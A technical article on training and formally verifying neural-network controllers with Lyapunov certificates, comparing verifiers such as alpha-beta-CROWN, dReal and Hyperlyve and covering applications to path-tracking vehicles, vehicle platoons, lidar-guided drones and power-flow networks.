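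The loss described so far has a useless solution. The condition exempts states with V ≥ ρ, so training can satisfy it almost everywhere by making V large. With ρ = 1, for example, V = 1,000,000x² gives a valid certificate for the halving loop, but it covers only states within 0.001 of the equilibrium.

Shi and colleagues prevent this by drawing random states from the box and measuring the share with V below ρ. If the share is under a chosen target, the loss adds a multiple of the average of

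ReLU(V(x) − ρ + ε)

over the sample, which pulls V down where it is too high. (The published formula reverses the signs of ρ and ε, but the text around it describes this version.) Unlike Yang and colleagues' term, this one needs no LQR solution to suggest which states the region should contain.

Shi and colleagues adjusted only the target from system to system, using 60 to 90 percent for the pendulum and the path-tracking vehicle and 10 percent for the rest. The term encourages a large region but does not guarantee one. The certified region fills about 8 percent of the box for the cart-pole but only about 1 percent for the six-state quadrotor.

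### Results for the planar quadrotor

The table compares certified training with Yang and colleagues' counterexample-guided method on the six-state quadrotor.

| | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 8.1 min | 1.5 h |
| Verification from the whole region | 1.1 h | 144 s |
| Verification from the saved partition | Not available | 49 s |
| Training plus fastest verification | 1.24 h | 1.51 h |
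| Volume of the certified region | 3.29 | 54.39 |

Even without the saved partition, verification was about 27 times as fast, for a region 16 times as large, because the networks were easier to bound. The partition made verification another three times as fast, but part of this gain came from work the program had already done during training. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues mention only a fivefold speed-up for a planar quadrotor and don't say which models they are comparing.

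The total time rose because training took 11 times as long. Certified training took longer in three of the five settings for which Shi and colleagues give both times. It was faster on the easier pendulum problem (1.7 minutes against 8.4) and the easier vehicle problem (3.3 minutes against 12.4). On the eight-state quadrotor, verification saved more time than training added. Fast verification matters more when an engineer has to run the verifier repeatedly, as in a search for the largest ρ.

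The two quadrotor regions may also come from different boxes. Yang and colleagues list a tilt limit of 90 degrees, while Shi and colleagues list 180, which doubles the box's volume. If both used the limits they list, the certified share of the box rose about eightfold, from 0.12 to 1.0 percent.

Networks trained this way are now used to test verifiers. The 2026 verification competition included a set of Lyapunov problems proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. According to Ladner and colleagues, these problems use Shi and colleagues' training method and replace the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network. Because the training favors networks with tight linear bounds, the problems may suit verifiers that use such bounds better than they suit other verifiers.

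### Success across repeated runs

Training starts from random weights and samples random states, so the same method can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Li and colleagues (2025) ran each method five times per system. They used the 2024 version of Shi and colleagues' method, so the published version may do better.

| System | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues (2024 version) | Li and colleagues (2025) |
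|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Double integrator | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Path tracking, weak steering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cart-pole | Not tested | 20% | 100% |
| PVTOL | Not tested | 80% | 100%, gradient search only |
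| Planar quadrotor | 100% | 80% | 100%, gradient search only |

Certified training did not succeed more often than counterexample-guided training on any system where Li and colleagues tested both. With five runs each, a difference of 20 points is a single run and therefore weak evidence, but the 20 percent success rate for the cart-pole means that four of five attempts failed. An engineer who needs only one certified controller can keep trying, though the failed attempts add to the training time. For the six-state systems, success in the last column means that a gradient search found no violation, while the other two columns report proofs.

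The repeated runs support the large gain on the quadrotor, where certified training gave an average volume of 44.5 and Yang and colleagues' method gave 2.3. For both versions of the path tracking problem, Shi and colleagues report larger regions than Yang and colleagues, but in the repeated runs certified training gave smaller ones on average, 15.3 against 24.1 with strong steering and 12.5 against 14.9 with weak steering.

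Li and colleagues' own regions are much larger still, but their volumes are not directly comparable with the others, partly because Li and colleagues use much larger final boxes. They also model the plant in continuous time, where the controller can react at every instant, whereas Shi and colleagues' quadrotor updates its input every 0.01 seconds. In one example, Li and colleagues' final box allows the quadrotor to spin at up to 88.8 radians per second, fast enough to turn about 51 degrees in 0.01 seconds. A controller that stabilizes the continuous model from such a state might fail on the discrete one.

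## Exact solvers, their speed, and how hard the problem is

For several years before researchers used α,β-CROWN to certify neural controllers, they gave the inequalities to general-purpose solvers from logic and optimization, which treat each ReLU exactly or work to a chosen precision. Linear bounds computed on graphics processors then outperformed these solvers on systems with more than two state coordinates. Two papers from November 2026 use exact methods again, and one describes proofs for systems with up to ten state coordinates that α,β-CROWN could not finish in an hour.

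### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for values that make a logical formula true. For a Lyapunov proof, the formula describes a state in the box, outside a small neighborhood of x*, at which V does not decrease. If the solver shows that no such state exists, V decreases everywhere in the box outside that neighborhood. Chang, Roohi and Gao used such a solver in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019) to find counterexamples while training a controller and a neural V together.

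The usual solver for this task is dReal. It stores a range for each coordinate and uses every condition in the formula to shrink the ranges. The condition x² ≥ 0.25, for example, reduces the range [0, 1] to [0.5, 1]. If a range becomes empty, the box contains no violation. If the ranges stop shrinking, dReal splits the box and continues.

dReal accepts sines, exponentials and tanh as well as polynomials, but only on a bounded region. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, contrast it with Z3, an algebraic solver that can handle unbounded regions but guarantees answers only for polynomials. With sines or tanh on an unbounded region, no algorithm can decide every case.

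To avoid splitting forever, dReal works with a tolerance δ. It returns either "unsat", which proves that no violation exists, or "δ-sat", which means that a violation would exist if every inequality were loosened by δ, so it can be a false alarm. In the halving loop with V = x², no state satisfies the violation condition −0.65x² > 0. With δ = 0.001, the loosened condition is −0.65x² > −0.001, which is true whenever |x| is below about 0.039. The engineer has to exclude at least this neighborhood to be sure of a proof. Shrinking its radius to 0.0001 requires a δ of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁹.

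### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program maximizes a function subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The whole numbers make it possible to represent a ReLU exactly. For a neuron whose input z lies between −1 and 1, the program introduces a switch a, which is 0 or 1, and two numbers r and s with

z = r − s, 0 ≤ r ≤ a, 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 − a.

If a = 1, then s = 0 and r = z. If a = 0, then r = 0 and z = −s. In both cases r equals ReLU(z).

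The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then allow every r between ReLU(z) and (z + 1)/2, which is the same triangle that linear bound propagation uses. If the resulting bound is too loose, the solver solves the cases a = 0 and a = 1 separately. This is branch-and-bound on neurons, with a linear program in place of each backward pass. The linear program uses all the constraints at once, so its bounds are tighter, but it takes longer to solve.

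Everything in the program has to be piecewise linear, so in 2021 Dai and colleagues replaced the plant with a ReLU network. In 2023, Wu and colleagues kept the original equations, divided the region into cells and bounded the plant on each cell with linear functions. Their method is exact for the networks but not for the plant, so the solver computes an upper bound on the change in V instead of its exact maximum. A negative bound proves the condition on the cell, while a positive one is inconclusive.

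*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, one of the two November 2026 papers, extends Wu and colleagues' method to functions V with quadratic terms. The extended method uses α,β-CROWN to bound the plant and CPLEX, a commercial optimizer, to solve the rest. In the paper's main design, V is half the squared length of G(x) − G(0), where G is a network that keeps the distance between any two outputs between half and twice the distance between their inputs. V therefore lies between 0.125|x|² and 2|x|².

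The table gives the average area of the certified region over five training runs. In the enlargement step, the program checks successive rings around the training box until one fails.

| Type of V | Pendulum, training box | Pendulum, enlarged | Path tracking, training box | Path tracking, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with limited stretching | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
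| Convex network plus absolute values | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Plain ReLU network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |

The new design did best inside both training boxes, but outside the path-tracking box, the plain quadratic function gave a certified region more than twice as large as any network's. Rounder sublevel sets also helped. When G could not stretch distances, the enlarged pendulum region grew to 1,511, although this was a single run. The method still requires V to decrease at every state in the box. It also excludes a neighborhood of the equilibrium, so it does not prove convergence to the equilibrium itself.

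A whole run, including training, averaged between one and six minutes on a desktop processor. Quadratic terms make the optimization harder. With a convex network, each round of training and checking on the pendulum took about twice as long with a quadratic term as with absolute values.

### Sums of squares

A polynomial that equals a sum of squares cannot be negative anywhere. For the halving loop, −F = 0.65x² is a square, which proves the decrease condition at every state, including those near the equilibrium, where box splitting stalls.

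For larger polynomials, a computer searches for the squares. It writes the polynomial as zᵀQz, where z lists products of the coordinates and Q is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Finding Q is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem with reliable solvers. To prove F ≤ 0 only where V is below ρ, the program looks for a sum of squares σ such that

−F − σ(ρ − V)

is also a sum of squares. Wherever V < ρ, the term σ(ρ − V) is at least zero, so −F must be too.

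The matrix Q grows quickly with the number of coordinates. For a polynomial of degree eight, it has 210 rows with six coordinates and 1,820 with twelve. Failing to write a polynomial as a sum of squares does not prove that it is negative somewhere, because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. The plant, the controller and V must also be polynomials, which rules out most neural networks unless the engineer replaces them with polynomial approximations.

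Restricting V to polynomials can also rule out a proof for a stable system. Every trajectory of

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂

converges to the origin, but Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved in 2011 that no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it on the whole plane. The function ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂² is one. On a bounded region a polynomial may be enough. Yarbrough and colleagues ran Fossil, a program that trains a polynomial V and checks it with dReal, on this system. It succeeded in 12 seconds with both coordinates between −10 and 10, but timed out after an hour when they widened the range of x₁ to ±100.

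### Listing the linear regions

Hyperlyve, the subject of the other November 2026 paper, checks a ReLU network V in continuous time by listing its linear regions, as SEEV does for barrier functions. The program works in three steps:

1. It finds one region of the first layer, crosses each of its faces by switching the corresponding neurons on or off, and repeats this from every new region.
2. It divides each region using the next layer's neurons. Regions from different parents never overlap, so separate processor cores can work on them without sharing a list.
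3. In each final region, it evaluates V at the corners and bounds the rate of change of V. If the bound is too loose, it tightens the bound with a linear program or splits the box around the region.

Checking the corners is enough to prove V positive, because a linear function on a region with flat sides takes its smallest value at a corner. The equilibrium must be a corner, since a linear function cannot have an isolated minimum inside a region. For V = |x| on [−1, 1], the regions are [−1, 0] and [0, 1], and V is 1, 0 and 1 at their corners. With the closed loop ẋ = −x, V's rate of change is −|x|, which is negative except at 0. The program excludes states whose coordinates are all smaller than 10⁻⁶.

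Yarbrough and colleagues report that their program, Hyperlyve, lists regions more than 150 times as fast as competing programs. This figure comes from an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 39,835 regions, on which Hyperlyve took 8 seconds and the slower of two competing programs took 1,212. The faster one took 350 seconds, and it was quicker than Hyperlyve on two networks with fewer than a thousand regions. On the largest network, Hyperlyve listed 6.4 million regions in eight coordinates in under 16 minutes, while both competing programs timed out after an hour.

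The methods accept different functions, and their failures mean different things:

| Method | Functions it accepts | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| dReal | Most smooth functions and ReLUs | A violation may exist within the tolerance δ |
| Mixed-integer programming | ReLU networks, quadratic terms, linear bounds on the plant | A violation may exist, or the bounds on the plant may be too loose |
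| Sums of squares | Polynomials | Inconclusive |
| Hyperlyve | ReLU network V, smooth closed loop | A counterexample, or no answer within the search limit |
| α,β-CROWN | Any operation with a bounding rule | A counterexample, or no answer within the time limit |

### α,β-CROWN against the older solvers

Yang and colleagues, who include developers of α,β-CROWN, compared it with Wu and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier.

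| System | State coordinates | Mixed-integer verifier | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 7.8 s | 11.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 448 s | 129 s |
| PVTOL | 6 | 1,935 s | 217 s |

The mixed-integer verifier was faster on the pendulum, but α,β-CROWN was 3.5 times as fast on the cart-pole and 9 times as fast on the PVTOL. Part of the difference comes from hardware, because mixed-integer solvers run on CPUs while α,β-CROWN runs on a GPU. The timings therefore don't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the hardware.

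The gap with dReal is much wider. Li and colleagues (2025), who also include developers of α,β-CROWN, found it about 30 to 10,000 times as fast as dReal in their two-dimensional proofs. dReal also runs on ordinary processors, and its interval reasoning gives looser bounds.

### Hyperlyve against current verifiers

Yarbrough and colleagues ran all the tests in the next table, which gives the time to prove valid Lyapunov functions, with a limit of one hour. The numbers of regions are approximate. Hyperlyve used a 64-core processor and no graphics processor. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, another general verifier, used a data-center graphics processor.

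| System | State coordinates | Regions of V | Hyperlyve | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 37 | 6.5 s | 14.7 s | 6.9 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 10,900 | 11.7 s | 32.7 s | 8.4 s |
| Two-joint robot arm with neural controller | 4 | 3,000 | 143 s | Over 1 h | Over 1 h |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 46 | 3.2 s | 140 s | Over 1 h |
| Epidemic model | 6 | 256 | 3.4 s | 21.8 s | Over 1 h |
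| Epidemic model | 7 to 10 | 107–184 | 3.2–3.3 s | Over 1 h | Over 1 h |

The robot arm is the most relevant result for neural control, because its controller has four layers of 64 tanh neurons and both general verifiers failed on it. The epidemic models have no controller. Their Lyapunov functions have only 24 neurons and at most a few hundred regions, so the proof is small even for the ten-dimensional model. α,β-CROWN has to relax the Lyapunov function and the plant together, which loosens its bounds. The comparison favors Hyperlyve in one respect, because all the Lyapunov functions came from its own training loop and have the ReLU form it requires.

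Hyperlyve was also much faster on nearly valid functions. Late in training, when the robot arm's V had a violation in only one region, Hyperlyve found it in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 3,160 seconds. Early in training on the Lorenz system, all three programs found a violation in about two seconds. Hyperlyve kept searching and found 221 violations within 12 seconds.

Yarbrough and colleagues also compared whole procedures, including training. For the pendulum, Hyperlyve took 11 seconds and Li and colleagues' two-stage method took 595 seconds. These times are harder to interpret because Hyperlyve trained a V with two layers of 8 neurons, while the two-stage method trained one with two layers of 40. The comparison also used a controller fixed in advance, although Li and colleagues designed their method to train one.

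V decreases throughout the box, and Yarbrough and colleagues count the whole box as certified, even though trajectories may leave it. In the system with no polynomial Lyapunov function, a trajectory that starts at (9, 10) has ẋ₁ = −9 + 90 = 81. It leaves the box of ±10 almost immediately, and x₁ exceeds 7,000 before it falls. This trajectory converges, but checking V only inside the box cannot prove this. The guaranteed region of attraction is a sublevel set that fits inside the box, so comparing the box's volume with the volumes of other methods' regions overstates the gain.

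### What the hardness result covers

A yes-or-no problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, such as a counterexample. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. If an algorithm could solve one of them in time that grows only polynomially with its size, P would equal NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

Yarbrough and colleagues give co-NP-completeness proofs for two problems. In both, someone has already supplied V as a ReLU network, and the region has flat sides:

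- deciding whether V is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else in the region;
- deciding whether a positive V decreases along the trajectories of a given smooth closed loop in continuous time.

Proving that V is positive is hard because the program must find the regions. If it already has a list of all their corners, it only has to evaluate V at each one. Proving the decrease condition can be hard even within a single region. Murty and Kabadi showed in 1987 that deciding whether a quadratic function reaches zero or more somewhere in a region with flat sides is NP-complete. If the gradient of V is (1, …, 1) and the components of the velocity add up to that quadratic function, the rate of change of V is the same function, so a fast test for violations would also solve Murty and Kabadi's problem quickly.

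The published proof leaves two details open, though neither suggests that the problem is easy. First, to go from one region to the whole of V, it relies on the claim that any union of NP-complete problems is NP-complete, which is false. A complete argument would also have to ensure that V decreases in all the other regions. Second, placing the problem in co-NP requires a quick and exact check of any counterexample, which is not available for every smooth closed loop.

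The result does not cover discrete time, smooth functions V or the search for a suitable V, though those problems may be just as hard. Deciding general properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Ahmadi proved in 2012 that deciding stability itself is strongly NP-hard even for systems whose equations contain only cubic terms.

Hardness also describes the worst case as problems grow, and the number of state coordinates strongly affects that growth. A layer of 40 ReLU neurons has about 1.1 trillion combinations of signs, but with two state coordinates at most 821 of them can occur, because 40 lines divide a plane into at most 821 regions. With six coordinates the limit is about 4.6 million. For a fixed number of coordinates, the number of regions in one layer grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, so small control systems can be manageable even though the general problem is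 not.

### The verifier competition

No single research group controls VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, and its organizers run every program on cloud machines of equal price. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the α,β-CROWN team's Lyapunov set, which contained 80 problems for a six-state quadrotor. Each problem covers the states where V is between two randomly chosen levels. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the properties and refuted the other 12, but the results list no other program for this set to compare it with.

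Another set in the same competition, cersyve, does allow one. A different team proposed its 12 safety-certificate problems, which have two to six state coordinates.

| Program | Proved | Refuted | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 120 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 6 | 100 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 6 | 80 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 6 | 60 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| CORA | 6 | 5 | −40 |

Four programs found all six counterexamples, so they differ only in their proofs. CORA solved 11 of the 12 problems but finished last because of a single penalty for an incorrect answer or a missing counterexample. With so few problems, the ranking is only a rough guide.

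The competition also shows that worst-case hardness need not prevent success on particular problems. One problem set translates logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables into ReLU networks, the kind of construction that researchers use to prove NP-hardness. Three programs, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 problems in the set.

The Lyapunov set returned in 2026, again with 80 problems and an average time limit of about 27 seconds each. The report by Ladner and colleagues lists seven programs besides α,β-CROWN as having attempted the set or the whole track that includes it. Vibecheck came second overall, behind α,β-CROWN, two months after its developers began writing it with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

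The organizers also changed how they check counterexamples, because in 2025 some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. An input must now lie exactly within the stated range. If the output violates the property only when the organizers allow an error of 10⁻⁴, the program still earns its points, but its answer cannot overturn another program's proof. This distinction matters for Lyapunov conditions because F is close to zero near the equilibrium.

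### Choosing a method

For most neural controllers with four or more state variables, α,β-CROWN is the best-supported choice. It accepts smooth and piecewise linear functions, works in discrete and continuous time, and can exempt states outside the sublevel set from verification. Its main drawback is that it needs a GPU to reach the speeds above.

Hyperlyve looks better when the controller is already fixed, the model is in continuous time and a small ReLU network can serve as V. The evidence comes from one group's tests, in which only two systems had neural controllers. Engineers considering it should first estimate the number of regions, which matters more than the number of state coordinates.

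Mixed-integer programming is competitive for two-coordinate systems with small ReLU networks, especially when no graphics processor is available. Sum-of-squares methods suit polynomial systems with few coordinates and can prove convergence to the equilibrium without excluding a neighborhood around it. dReal is usually too slow for a training loop, but it can recheck a finished two-dimensional certificate. dReal and α,β-CROWN use different bounding methods and share no code, so a programming error in one is unlikely to affect the other.

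## What has been certified for vehicles, robots and power grids

Most stability proofs for a single machine with a neural controller cover simplified models with two to eight state variables. Verifiers can handle larger systems made of many similar parts, such as a line of 50 vehicles or a microgrid of 50 inverters, because they can check a few parts separately. In power systems, verifiers have mostly checked networks that predict how power flows, which is a different problem from keeping a grid stable.

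### Following a path

The standard driving benchmark is the path-tracking vehicle, whose two state coordinates are its distance e from the path and its heading error θ. In the version that Shi and colleagues certify, one time step of Δt = 0.05 seconds gives

e⁺ = e + s·sin θ·Δt,

θ⁺ = θ + s·(u/l − cos θ/(r − s·sin θ))·Δt,

where s = 2 meters per second is the constant speed, l = 1 meter is the wheelbase and r = 10 meters is the radius of the circular path. The term u/l is the curvature of the car's own track, so u is the tangent of the steering angle. A steady u of 0.1 keeps the car on the circle.

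The last fraction in the second equation accounts for the bend of the path. Its denominator should be r − e, because a car e meters inside the circle drives around a smaller circle with that radius. The published equation instead subtracts the sideways speed, s·sin θ, from r. The certificate covers only the published equation, which nearly agrees with the corrected one close to the path. For a car 3 meters inside the path and parallel to it, however, the direction of the path changes by 0.20 radians per second in the published equation and by 0.29 in the corrected one.

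The box allows errors of up to 3 meters and 3 radians, so it includes cars that face almost backward. With steering angles of up to 40 degrees, the certified region fills 58 percent of the box, and α,β-CROWN verified it in 3.0 seconds, starting from the partition saved during training. With steering limited to 27 degrees, the region fills 39 percent of the box, and verification took 3.6 seconds.

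The certificate guarantees that a car starting in the region returns to the path, as long as its motion follows the equations. It does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane. A lane is typically about 3.5 meters wide, so a car 3 meters from the middle is in the next lane or off the road. An engineer can get a lane-keeping guarantee from the same proof by choosing a level ρ low enough that every state with V below ρ lies between the lane markings. That set is also forward invariant, but it contains fewer starting states.

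The model suits a delivery robot or a parking maneuver better than highway driving, because its speed is fixed at 7 kilometers per hour, at which tires barely slip. A model with tire slip needs at least two more coordinates, the sideways velocity and the turning rate. A varying speed would add another, either as a state or as an unknown that the proof has to cover. The benchmark also assumes exact measurements of both errors and includes no other traffic.

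### A line of vehicles

In traffic, each vehicle reacts to the one ahead, so a small change in speed can grow along the line. If every vehicle changes its speed by 10 percent more than the one in front, a slowdown of 0.1 meters per second at the first vehicle becomes about 10.7 meters per second at the fiftieth. Each vehicle may still be stable on its own, since it returns to its cruising speed once the one ahead does. String stability means that changes in speed do not grow along the line.

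Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, prove a version called scalable input-to-state stability. It requires that at every step k

max |x_i(k)| ≤ β(max |x_i(0)|, k) + μ(D),

where x_i is the state of vehicle i, D is the size of the largest disturbance and both maxima run over all vehicles. The function β falls to zero as k grows. The important condition is that neither β nor μ depends on the number of vehicles.

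The certificate gives each vehicle its own function V_i, which is zero at the vehicle's equilibrium and grows with the size of its state. It must satisfy

V_i(x_i⁺) ≤ γ_ii V_i(x_i) + Σ γ_ij V_j(x_j) + ψ|d_i|,

where the sum runs over the neighbors j that affect vehicle i, and d_i is the disturbance acting on it. The gains γ of each vehicle must add up to at most 1 − ε for some positive ε.

To see why this is enough, let M be the largest of all the V_i. Replacing every V on the right-hand side with M gives

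M⁺ ≤ (1 − ε)M + ψD.

Applying this repeatedly shows that M eventually falls to about ψD/ε or below, regardless of the number of vehicles in the line. For example, if each vehicle has a gain of 0.6 on its own V and 0.3 on the V of the vehicle ahead, then ε is 0.1 and the limit is 10ψD. If a disturbance hits only the lead vehicle and the others start at equilibrium, each follower's largest V is at most 0.3/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75 times that of the vehicle ahead, so the disturbance fades along the line.

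The argument assumes that every state stays in the region where the verifier checked the inequalities. An engineer can ensure this with a sublevel set, as for a single system. The states with V_i ≤ c must lie inside the checked region, and no vehicle may leave that region in one step. Then, if every V_i starts at or below c and ψD is at most εc, M never rises above c.

### Certifying large networks from small parts

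Each inequality involves only one vehicle and its neighbors. A vehicle in this model has two state coordinates, its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. If it reacts only to the vehicle ahead, its inequality involves four state coordinates and a disturbance. A single Lyapunov function for 50 vehicles would involve 100 coordinates, far more than any verifier could split.

Zhou and colleagues also prove several results that reduce the number of separate checks:

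- *Reuse.* If an agent (a vehicle, drone or inverter) and its neighbors follow the same equations as a group in a network that has already passed, the old functions and gains also work for the new group.
- *Symmetry.* Agents that can trade places without changing the network can share one function, the largest of their individual functions at each state. In a star-shaped network with identical outer agents, one check covers all of them. The hub needs its own check, which involves every outer agent and so becomes harder as the star grows.
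- *Extension.* Adding a vehicle to the back of a line requires only the new vehicle's inequality, provided that the vehicles ahead do not react to it.
- *Parameter ranges.* If the next state depends linearly on some uncertain parameters and each V_i is convex, the verifier only has to check the extreme parameter values. The next state for any value in between is an average of the extreme cases, and a convex function of an average is at most the average of its values.

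As printed, the definition behind the reuse result matches every agent of the new network to a different agent of the old one, so the new network could not be larger. This does not matter for a line of identical vehicles, because if all followers share one function and the same gains, a single inequality covers every follower in a line of any length.

The tests covered a line of human-driven and automated cars, a formation of drones and a microgrid. The controllers and the functions V_i are networks with three layers and 64 neurons in each hidden layer. Other networks, trained on data, replace the equations of motion, and the inequality includes a margin for their error. The table compares training and verifying every agent with doing so only for the agents left after the reduction. The time limit was four hours.

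| System | Agents | All agents, total time | Reduced, total time | Reduced, verification only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of vehicles | 10 | 1,773 s | 1,108 s | 41 s |
| Line of vehicles | 50 | Over 4 h | 1,108 s | 47 s |
| Drone formation | 6 | Over 4 h | 1,200 s | 785 s |
| Drone formation | 20 | Over 4 h | 1,210 s | 791 s |
| Microgrid | 10 | Over 4 h | 920 s | 521 s |
| Microgrid | 50 | Over 4 h | 1,051 s | 614 s |

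The reduced times barely change with the number of agents, because a larger network mostly adds copies of the same parts. When the line grew from five vehicles to ten, verifying only the new ones took 61 seconds, compared with 236 seconds for the whole line. The total time for vehicles fell by only 11 percent, because most of it is spent on training.

Zhou and colleagues also simulated the line with a lead vehicle whose speed rose and fell every 15 seconds. They recorded the largest gain, where gain is the size of a vehicle's speed oscillation relative to that of the vehicle ahead.

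| Controller | Swings of 4 m/s | Swings of 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from reinforcement learning | 1.001 | 4.606 |
| Earlier method with separate certificates for each part | 0.995 | 1.116 |
| Certified for string stability | 0.993 | 0.993 |

The certified controller keeps the oscillation from growing but damps it only slightly. If every gap had the largest gain, the fiftieth vehicle's swings would still be about 72 percent as large as the leader's. The certified controller is clearly better than the original only for the larger swings, which the original amplifies severely.

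The results come from simulation. Zhou and colleagues give no numerical limits for the gaps and speeds the proof covers, so it is hard to tell how much everyday driving it applies to. They name α,β-CROWN and Marabou, another neural-network verifier, as suitable but do not report which one produced the proofs. Their equations also leave out the delay between a change in the traffic ahead and the vehicle's reaction, although such delays are a common cause of stop-and-go traffic.

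### A drone with six distance measurements

Most certified controllers receive the exact state as input, but a real drone has to work out its state from sensors. Yang and colleagues certified a planar quadrotor that holds a constant height of one meter using only a lidar, which measures distance with laser beams. Its six beams point downward, spread over 27 degrees on either side, and reach at most 5 meters. The model's true state consists of height, tilt and their rates of change. It leaves out horizontal position, which does not matter above flat ground.

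A beam that meets the ground at an angle travels farther than the drone's height. When the drone is level at one meter, both outer beams measure 1.12 meters. If it tilts by 0.1 radians, one measures 1.07 meters and the other 1.19. A single set of readings therefore depends on the drone's height and tilt but not its velocity, which the drone has to estimate from a series of readings.

A second network, the observer, helps to do this. Let x̂ be the estimated state, y the lidar readings and h(x̂) the readings that the estimate predicts. The next estimate is

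x̂⁺ = f(x̂, u) + φ(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ(x̂, 0),

where f is the plant model and φ is the observer network. The model moves the estimate forward, and the network corrects it according to the difference between the measured and predicted readings. If the estimate is exact, this difference is zero, the last two terms cancel and the next estimate is exact too. Engineers have long used this design with a fixed matrix in place of the network, under the name Luenberger observer.

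The controller computes its output u = π(x̂, y) from both the estimate x̂ and the raw readings y. Two true states can produce the same estimate, and the readings let the controller respond to them differently.

The estimation error e = x̂ − x has to be part of the proof because the next true state depends on the control input, which depends on the estimate. The halving loop shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose its controller acts on an estimate, so that u = −(x + e), and suppose the observer halves the error at every step. The closed loop is then

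x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.5e, e⁺ = 0.5e.

At x = 0 and e = 1, the next value of x is −0.5, so V = x² rises from 0 to 0.25. The old certificate fails even though the loop converges. The function V = x² + 2e², which depends on both coordinates, works because its next value, 0.25(x − e)² + 0.5e², is never more than half its present value.

The drone's four estimation errors bring the total to eight coordinates and make training harder. Yang and colleagues found that the observer easily became unstable during training, so they penalized errors in its predicted next state. The final controller and observer each have two layers of eight neurons, and V is quadratic in the eight coordinates.

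The box is small, with a volume of about 10⁻³ in the mixed units of its eight coordinates. The height may be off by up to 10 centimeters and the tilt by up to 36 degrees, with vertical speeds of up to 0.2 meters per second and rotation of up to 36 degrees per second. The estimate of each of these four quantities may be off by up to half as much, so the guarantee begins only once the estimate is already fairly good.

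Certified training later enlarged the certified region and shortened the proof.

| | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 7.5 min | 2.0 h |
| Verification | 8.9 h | 0.8 h |
| Total | 9.0 h | 2.8 h |
| Certified volume | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Share of the box | 0.0007% | 0.11% |

The 164-fold growth in volume is misleading, because in eight dimensions stretching a region by a factor of 1.9 along every coordinate has the same effect. The share of 0.11 percent may also understate the region's extent, because the sublevel sets are ellipsoids, and even one that touches every face of the box fills only 1.6 percent of it. An ellipsoid that extends 72 percent of the way to each face would have the volume that Shi and colleagues report and would include height errors of up to 7 centimeters. The corresponding figure for Yang and colleagues' region is 38 percent.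 The actual regions are probably longer in some directions and shorter in others.

The two versions may also have different sensors. Shi and colleagues say they follow the earlier setting, but their equations have four beams instead of six.

In simulation, the first controller also worked far outside its certified region. It brought the drone to the right height from most states in the box. In one example, it did so from an estimate that was off by half a meter, ten times the box's limit.

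Yang and colleagues used the same method for a pendulum whose controller receives only the angle. The problem's four coordinates are the angle, the angular velocity and two estimation errors. The motor has a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. The proof took 94 seconds.

### From models to robots

The lidar proof covers uncertainty only in the starting state and the starting estimate. It assumes noise-free readings, flat ground and no wind. Noise would keep disturbing the estimate, so the error could not shrink to zero, and the proof could show at most that the drone stays close to its target. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues report a flight test.

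A drone that moves freely in space has 12 state coordinates, or 24 if the estimation error for each is included. Halving every side of a 24-dimensional box produces about 17 million smaller boxes.

The formation of 20 drones that Zhou and colleagues certified moves in three dimensions, but each drone's state consists only of its position and velocity, because the model treats the drone as a point with controllable acceleration and ignores the time it takes to tilt. The inequality for each follower involves its own six coordinates and the six of the drone it follows. This may explain why verification took about 13 minutes for the drones and less than one minute for the vehicles.

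Yang and colleagues suggest cameras and three-dimensional laser scans as the next step. With a camera, the proof would need an equation for every pixel as a function of the drone's state, so h would be far more complicated than it is for six distances to flat ground.

### Networks that predict power flow

Grid operators repeatedly solve a problem called optimal power flow, which is to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading any line. Solving it exactly can be slow, so researchers train networks to predict the answer from the demand. To be safe, the predicted settings must stay within the grid's limits for every demand in a range. Suppose total demand lies between 80 and 120 megawatts, and a network sets one generator to half the demand plus 2 megawatts. If the generator's limit is 60 megawatts, the setting is acceptable up to a demand of 116 megawatts and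 exceeds the limit by 2 megawatts at a demand of 120.

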